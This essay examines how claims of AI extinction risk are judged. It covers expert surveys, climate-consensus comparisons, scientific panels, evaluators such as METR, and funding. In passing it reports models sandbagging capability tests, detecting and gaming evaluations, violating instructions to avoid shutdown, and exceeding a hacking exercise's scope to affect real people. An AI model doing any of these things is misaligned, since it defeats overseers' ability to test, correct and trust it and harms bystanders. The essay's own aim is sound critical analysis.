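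Reporting the mean instead of the median can triple the result. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.1%, almost exactly the survey's figures for the basic question. The two highest answers account for four-fifths of that mean. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean makes sense for someone who thinks all ten are equally likely to have the right answer.

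### Who counts as an expert?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to compare specialists with superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The participants spent months debating in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and hardly changed each other's minds.

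Officials could reasonably prefer either group. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. The experts know the technology, but there were few of them, and the margin of error on their 3% estimate ran from about 0.5% to 10%. Superforecasters also sometimes expect more from AI than experts do. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, they thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). That question was about progress, so the answers don't show whether their estimates of extinction risk have risen.

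The spring survey belongs to a panel the institute started in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The work was careful, but a reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers in *Introducing LEAP* when it said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Someone who expects 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is very unlikely.

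Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that most goals would lead an AI to seek resources. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

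Field's result suggests that the skeptics have not heard the arguments, but it could equally mean that people who find the arguments silly don't learn the vocabulary, while those who find them frightening read more. Because a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, testing them would require an experiment that taught the ideas to a random half of the experts.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a self-selected group, people attending a Harvard event on AI risk, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was already about 50% before the speakers began.

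### What the missing 85% could change

Suppose 15% of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and 40% of those put the risk at 10% or more. That is 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.40). The views of the other 85% are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them would put the risk that high, to 91%, if all of them would.

The 2023 survey gives nearly the same range. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad results, 38%, or about 1,028, put the chance at 10% or more. Among all 18,459 people with working addresses, the share who would do so is between 5.6% and 90.9%. If those who didn't answer were half as likely as those who did to put the chance that high, the share would be about 22%.

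The median is more sensitive to nonresponse. On the same question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done so, which is a fairly modest difference, the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think the difference was small. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Most persuasively, the median was also 5% among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result did not come only from enthusiasts for the subject.

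Some skeptics declined to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and decided not to answer because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. But only 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If all of them had answered below 10%, the share of answers of 10% or more would fall from 38% to about 32%. The larger unknown is the views of the roughly 15,000 people who never opened it. Most were probably busy, and the survey can't show whether busy researchers are less worried.

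### One number with several meanings

Insiders call a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). The term began partly as a joke, and it has no agreed definition or time frame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. It lists figures from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

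That list gives Paul Christiano's estimate as 46%. In an April 2023 post, he had put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die at 20%, so reading 46% as his estimate of extinction more than doubles it. The same list gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%. Hinton has said that his own view is above 50% and that he lowers it because other experts disagree.

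Writers can misstate a forecast's dates as easily as its definitions. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that Evan Hubinger's "10%" gave a wild claim the authority of science. She quoted him correctly as saying "within the next decade", but then described the same figure as the chance of destruction by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

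Splitting the estimate into parts doesn't necessarily improve it. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the probability into four components, but it uses values chosen to reproduce totals people had already announced, and describes them as "rough numerical guesses". The components therefore can't be used to check those totals. A rough number still has some use, because a listener can learn from "10%" that Hubinger takes extinction far more seriously than LeCun does, which the word "possible" wouldn't show. Axios suggested that inside a laboratory the figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear the odds of a plane crash.

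### Counting papers about the climate

Advocates of action on climate change also quote a percentage, usually 97%, but it comes from a different kind of study. In 2004 Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers that a database listed under "global climate change". Three-quarters stated or implied that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming. The rest took no position.

John Cook and colleagues extended the method in 2013 to 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position, and 97.1% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. The economist Richard Tol objected that the volunteers who rated the abstracts had made many mistakes, and calculated a corrected figure of about 91%. Cook's group replied that his correction implied some 300 dissenting papers that nobody could find. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 abstracts stated outright that people had caused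 most of the warming. That is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the 97% as agreement on that stronger claim, although scientists seldom use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept.

Cook's team also e-mailed about 8,500 of the authors and asked them to rate their own papers. 14% replied, a slightly smaller share than answered AI Impacts. Nonresponse mattered less here, because the team had already rated the abstracts of those who didn't reply. Those who did reply gave almost the same result, 97.2%. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were skeptical.

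The climate consensus studies counted scientists' published conclusions about warming that thermometers had already recorded. They still measured agreement, not whether the conclusions were true. A similar count in the 1930s would probably have found that most meteorologists wrongly believed extra carbon dioxide had no effect. But a reader who doubts the 97% figure can look up the papers and examine their data, while an AI researcher's 5% estimate usually has no published analysis or data behind it.

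A closer parallel is the *Guardian*'s 2024 survey of climate scientists about future warming. The newspaper wrote to 843 senior IPCC authors, and 380 replied. About 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century, but others expected much less. The scientists agreed about the cause of past warming, yet their forecasts depended on what governments would do, a subject on which they had no special expertise. AI researchers face the same problem, and they also disagree about the science.

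Counting AI papers would not fix this, because most machine learning papers have no reason to mention extinction. Those that do come mostly from people who chose the subject because it worried them.

### A thousand researchers

The usefulness of AI surveys depends on the claim they are meant to support. Grace and colleagues found more than 1,000 published AI researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad result at 10% or higher. For years before that, critics could say that the people who built AI did not worry about it, as Andrew Ng implied when he compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Because the finding is a count of people, it would remain true even if every researcher who ignored the survey invitation thought the idea absurd.

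Of all respondents, 68% thought good results from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance. About 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, so many evidently thought both that the problem was real and that the public discussion of it was poor.

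The case against the surveys is that officials and reporters treat the 5% as a measurement. Only about a tenth of the respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and none had a track record of predicting extinctions. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and suggests responding with more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers. It also points out that governments can't avoid guessing, since deciding to leave AI alone relies on a guess that the risk is low.

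That seems right, and it limits what a legislator can do with the figure. A thousand concerned specialists are a good reason to pay for an investigation. But it would be a mistake to multiply 5% by the eight billion people alive to get 400 million expected deaths. Astronomers could do this kind of calculation for asteroids because they had counted craters.

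## Official assessments and professional societies in AI

Officials tend to give a panel more weight than a survey because panel members have to debate the question and sign a text, while survey respondents answer alone and don't have to defend their numbers. The first panel of AI scientists to consider whether machines might escape human control thought it unlikely and wanted to tell the public so.

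### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, assembled a panel of 25 prominent AI scientists to study the long-term future of their field. He and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among the members Andrew Ng, who later made the remark about overpopulation on Mars, and Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI.

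The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference center where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently paused some experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

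Members of the subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control" were skeptical of an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". But the chairs' interim report gives almost no rationale beyond the slow pace of progress. The chairs wrote that the final report had not yet come out, and none seems to have appeared since.

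The panel was more open-minded than this suggests. It wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. Another subgroup warned, correctly as it turned out, that criminals and hostile governments might use AI in computer viruses, although the chairs knew of no case at the time.

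In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Slow progress had been a fair reason to think the problem was distant, but not to think that people could control a far more capable system. The panel does not seem to have separated these two questions. Its members also emphasized that the warnings came from novelists and futurists, which is close to the boundary-work Gieryn described.

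The panel did lead to a lasting institution. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project of that name to the 2008 study. The project commissions a new panel every few years, and its first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

### From science fiction to chapter five

AAAI's next big presidential panel treated safety as an ordinary part of the field. Francesca Rossi, the society's outgoing president, chaired a group of 24 researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) lists "AI Ethics & Safety" fifth, after reasoning, factuality, agents and evaluation. Artificial general intelligence and the gap between perception and reality each have their own chapter. News coverage, such as Gizmodo's *AI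 Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, concentrated on the survey result about scaling.

The 2009 panel reached a conclusion about loss of control with little research to support it. The 2025 panel had far more research available and described it without estimating how likely a disaster was. This made the subject respectable within the field but gave legislators no judgment of the risk.

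AAAI doesn't seem to have campaigned on AI risk the way the aerospace engineers' society did on asteroids, perhaps because action on AI risk would restrict many of its members' work rather than bring them contracts.

People who wanted a society devoted to AI risk founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the summit at which JD Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety. Its name combines the concerns of two groups that had often quarreled, people worried about future catastrophe and people worried about harms AI is already doing. According to Frickel and Gross's theory, regular meetings of this kind should help a movement recruit. But outsiders learn less from the association's endorsement of a warning than they would from AAAI's, since most of the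 association's members presumably joined because they were already concerned.

### What peer review can check

Some of the research now goes through ordinary peer review. In 2025 a leading machine learning conference published a paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. But the UN's scientific panel cites a preprint for the related claim that models can often detect when someone is testing them, and much of the panel's evidence on what the newest models can do in cyberattacks comes from Anthropic's website. In 2025 AAAI raised concerns about the resilience of peer review, because researchers now release papers immediately without waiting for review.

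Peer review at AI conferences is also inconsistent. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, in AI safety or any other part of the field.

Reviewers can check whether a model did what a paper reports and whether the experiment supports the conclusion, but they have no similar way to check a forecast that AI will kill everyone. Arguments about extinction appear in good journals, but usually as philosophy or commentary. In 2024 *Science* published an article in its policy opinion section in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Someone who says that peer-reviewed research supports the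 extinction claim may mean only that reviewers accepted some of the experiments people cite for it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, and Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, became its chair. The British government commissions the report, and its secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations. For the second edition, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the independent experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment but could not remove anything.

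An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, openly set out experts' differing views, including on the likelihood of extreme risks. The first full edition, in January 2025, defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It found broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this. Some experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

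The February 2026 edition again judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but said they were improving in relevant ways. It also said models had become more likely to recognize tests and find loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second.

The reports make no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes, but readers don't always notice this. A caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) said that the first edition had "pushed for tighter regulations". Bengio, who chaired the report, was warning reporters about the AI race at the time, and it is easy to confuse his opinions with the report's findings.

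### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to Shein's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026), the UN picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

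The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows signs of haste. The panel first met in March and published the report, its first assessment, on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The disclaimer affirms the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous".

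The panel was blunter about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report was. The panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also reported that models in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It mentioned catastrophic outcomes but not human extinction, and it gave no probabilities.

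The General Assembly had told the panel to document disagreements as well as consensus. The panel did this well for economics, where it set out growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explained the assumptions behind them. It did not say whether its members disagreed about loss of control, or on which points. It also left loss of control out of its examples of areas where science cannot yet reach confident conclusions, which include jobs, productivity and biological weapons. A reader could easily conclude that experts have settled the question, even though the International AI Safety Report had found them deeply divided a year and a half earlier.

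The two reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio helps lead both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for the statement that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The reports agree partly because one relies on the other, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two separate investigations. The National Academy's endorsements of SETI had the same weakness.

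In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Scientists can't guarantee the safety of most new technologies, and they couldn't give a guarantee whether the risk was one in three or one in a million, so this conclusion is less startling than Shein's article suggested. The finding that methods for testing and controlling AI systems are weak is more informative.

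The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the report to argue for action. In February he had promised "Less hype, less fear", as SpaceDaily reported. At the launch he told governments not to wait and said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News (2026). The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems.

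### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British body became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long.

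The two institutes had different priorities after they were renamed. The British institute continued to study loss of control, and that July it announced a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. The American center's new instructions stressed "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, along with the dangers of foreign AI systems, but didn't mention loss of control. Because "security" is a vague term, using it can protect work on catastrophic risk from politicians who dislike talk of safety, but it can also justify leaving out any danger that doesn't come from an enemy.

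Unlike the scientific panels, these institutes can test models themselves. In 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the company's usual safeguards switched off and internet access left on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published these findings in August, and Anthropic responded in October with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's setup was partly to blame, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. Still, the public learned of the behavior from a government body that had observed it directly, so it did not have to rely on the company's account.

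### Assessors inside the company

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has tried to judge a company's safety from the company's own evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR gave its assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

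Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reassurance weakens as the models improve. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had no independent access to the models or the staff, and the company could have vetoed publication. They disclosed all this, and said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions. That is reassuring about the final text, but readers still can't tell from it what Anthropic may have left out of the internal version.

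Anthropic has since offered more access, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like that of employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

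The first results came out on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more of a problem because another expert might have read it differently.

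A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic by finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't an adequate check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

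The comparison with auditors is fair, except that accountants apply shared standards, which AI evaluators still lack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that companies' training may have taught models to do well on the tests. She worries that the field can't develop such standards while outsiders have to trust private judgment. Replacing METR with a government inspector would solve the problem of authority, but the inspector would have no better methods.

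### Is there an IPCC for AI?

Calls for an international AI panel modeled on the IPCC date back to at least 2018, when France and Canada proposed one. The United States resisted, and the proposal became a looser partnership that funded projects and expert groups. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, revived the idea with an emphasis on safety. The UN's AI panel is the closest to this model so far. Like the IPCC, it does no original research and has members from every region.

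Governments don't approve the text of the UN panel's report, however, and the report states that it does not represent the views of the United Nations or any government. Without the IPCC's line-by-line bargaining, the panel was able to finish in about three months. But a government that dislikes the findings can say it never accepted them.

The IPCC's schedule would not work for AI. Its major reports come out six or seven years apart. According to the UN panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The growth over any period is

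growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

so over a single year it would be between about 3-fold and 8-fold. Over six years, even the slower rate gives more than a thousandfold. Annual reports help, but they can still be out of date when they appear. The authors of the first International AI Safety Report stopped writing on December 5, 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced a model called o3 that did far better on several hard tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front. His team has since issued shorter updates between editions.

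Access to evidence is a harder problem. Anyone could look at Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements, and rival groups could take their own. But in AI, private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the UN panel, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A panel that reviews published research will miss much of what matters, as the METR redactions show. Congress could require disclosure, which no scientific panel can do.

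The most serious difference from climate science may be that AI has no agreed theory. Charney's group could check its computer models against accepted physics. AI researchers have no equation that relates a model's training to the chance that it will resist control. They rely on test results, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that temperature readings don't have.

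More research might eventually produce a theory. For now, an AI panel is closer to the position of climate scientists in the 1950s than in 1988, when the IPCC first met. It can usefully report what models have done and which arguments have failed, but it can't yet turn those findings into a probability of extinction that deserves the trust people give the IPCC's temperature projections.

### Should a panel try to agree?

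Officials have good reason to want consensus, because a minister who reads that some experts expect a disaster and others find it implausible can pick whichever group suits him. Fossil fuel companies spent years encouraging politicians to do that, and the IPCC's agreed summaries made it harder. If the UN's AI panel had published 40 separate opinions, Guterres could hardly have told governments that they now knew.

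The argument against relying on consensus is that agreement is informative only when evidence produced it. In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the IPCC's search for consensus had led it to neglect less likely but more damaging outcomes, such as rapid loss of the ice sheets. The same neglect would do more harm in AI, where people mainly want to know about the unlikely, damaging outcomes.

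When an assessment simply reports disagreement, its writers must still decide which dissenters to mention, and readers told only that views differ widely don't learn how many people hold each view or why. The Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) avoids these problems by seeking agreement on what to study. Its list includes ways to assess the risk of losing control, which people who disagree about that risk can all support. But this kind of consensus is easy to reach, because researchers seldom object to more research.

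A panel could instead agree on what models have done in tests, then have each member estimate the danger separately and give reasons. These estimates would be no more reliable than the survey answers, but readers could see which assumptions the members disagree about. A single agreed figure would probably anchor later estimates, as Charney's range did, even though it would have much less physics to support it.

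The 2009 panel is the clearest example of the danger of agreeing too early. If AAAI had carried out its plan to reassure the public, it would have used its authority to discourage research on a problem that many of its members took seriously within five years. An alarming consensus could fail just as badly. If a UN panel endorsed the fear that AI will kill everyone before 2030 and this didn't happen, opponents would cite the error for decades, as they still cite the IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers, and would probably use it against sound warnings too.

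A captured panel would mislead people even if every member were sincere. The UN panel includes Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Both companies sell AI. Bengio, another member, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so opponents could just as easily say that people worried about AI have captured the panel. Excluding everyone with an interest or a public opinion would leave few people who know the subject. A better safeguard is to show how the report was written. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' answers after each report, and the UN panel could do the same with its first full report, due in 2027.

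## Who pays for AI risk work and who gains from the warnings

For most of the AI extinction claim's history, the money for the institutes, fellowships and surveys that brought it to officials' attention came from a few rich people who already believed it. Tracing this funding takes more work than checking a panel's members for conflicts of interest, which is fairly easy because their names are on the report.

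### From a few million dollars to hundreds of millions

The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1 million to the institute that Yudkowsky had helped start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Cambridge center that a newspaper called a "Terminator centre". In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. About 300 teams applied for a share, and that July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Bostrom got the largest grant, but others went to established computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Thomas Dietterich. The grants gave people with secure reputations a reason to work on a subject that most of their colleagues ignored.

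Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, soon became a more important funder than Musk. It gave $5.5 million in 2016 to start a center for Russell at Berkeley, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million in 2019 to start a security think tank at Georgetown University. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it had by then given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of advanced AI. A broader count that includes a second grant fund comes to about $400 million for 2025 alone. The other main donors gave roughly $150 million that year, so Coefficient supplied around 70% of the total. It may give $1 billion in 2026.

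For a few months in 2022, the field had another very large donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund he launched that February had committed $132 million to AI and several other causes by the end of June. FTX went bankrupt in November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Grantees lost money they had planned on, and some returned what they had already received. The field got through the loss mainly because Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, was still funding it. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $6.5 million from FTX that year. Open Philanthropy gave the center about $5 million in November, and six months later the center published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

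Several donors also owned part of the companies that worried them. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz joined it, and FTX invested about $500 million the next year. When AI companies become more valuable, these donors have more to spend on warning about AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million in 2026 to work that includes AI safety. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to watch for loss of control. It recommends that the body be paid for by donors fully independent of the AI companies, a condition few of the largest donors would meet.

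Governments started funding this work late and often shared the cost with private funders. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million program on safe machine learning, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund for alignment research whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon.

AI companies pay for much of the safety research, but they can stop at any time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to Jan Leike's team, which worked on controlling superhuman systems. Former employees later said the team never got it, and the company disbanded the team after Leike resigned. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach, to find out what kinds of work companies were likely to neglect and leave to governments and philanthropists.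 Companies have the most reason to study problems that also make their current products worse, such as a chatbot that ignores instructions.

### What the money bought

Much of the money went to training people. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy approved about $1 million for a single engineering course, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. A larger program, MATS, pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years and that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

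Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organization whose staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

Some of the money paid for evidence that officials now use. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million over three years and helped pay for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but it did not fund the 2022 tournament. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely, and the institute published their estimate even though its donor was worried about the risk. Donors probably had more influence over which questions researchers asked than over the answers.

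Academic respect was harder to win with money. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had thought of the field as "very fringe". Researchers in the field often posted their work on their own web forums instead of submitting it for peer review. When Krueger asked why, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

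Donations brought little political support before 2023. Donors had been funding this work for well over a decade when people in the White House press room laughed at Yudkowsky's warning. Officials began to respond only after ChatGPT appeared and Hinton left Google. By then, donors had funded a group of trained people who could brief a minister or draft a bill at short notice. SETI's supporters also had private money, but they never had staff in so many government offices.

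### Did the donors choose the questions?

A field with one dominant donor may study whatever that donor finds interesting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes this concern from a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and described an "epistemic community", a group that shares moral commitments and ways of deciding what is true. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, get career advice from a nonprofit, enter an essay contest and then join an AI company. She would meet many people who agreed with her, but the same few donors may have paid for every step before the job, so that agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

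Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar and that took up AI risk early. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects the movement's concerns to technical problems in the field. Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the world into paperclips because its instructions don't forbid it, and engineers now study a milder version of this problem, called "negative side effects".

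According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people behave with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Yet large grant programs, including OpenAI's and the British institute's, have mostly paid for technical alignment. The field therefore knows more about how models behave in tests than about whether a tired employee will notice a model misbehaving.

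Insiders worry about this too. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calling the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". He blamed the popularity of this specialty, which studies what happens inside a model, partly on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers had hoped to find language and read too much into the apes' signs. Summerfield's group feared that a close-knit community that expects rogue AI could make the same mistake.

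In a 2024 paper, summarized in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI to a set of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions. They argue that these ideologies descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. In their view, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction belong to one movement, and both distract from the harm AI companies are already doing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument, calling it unsurprising that a field with these roots does not consider racism catastrophic enough to address.

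The argument about origins is the weaker part. Some transhumanists did admire eugenics, but we can't learn from an idea's history whether a machine would resist correction. The worry also predates the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines dominate people, and Turing had said something similar in 1951. The supposed bundle also includes both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it.

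The point about priorities is stronger. Safety rules usually define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage from a single incident, as California's law does. An algorithm that wrongly denies thousands of people a loan each year may never reach that threshold. People from a different background might have defined catastrophe differently.

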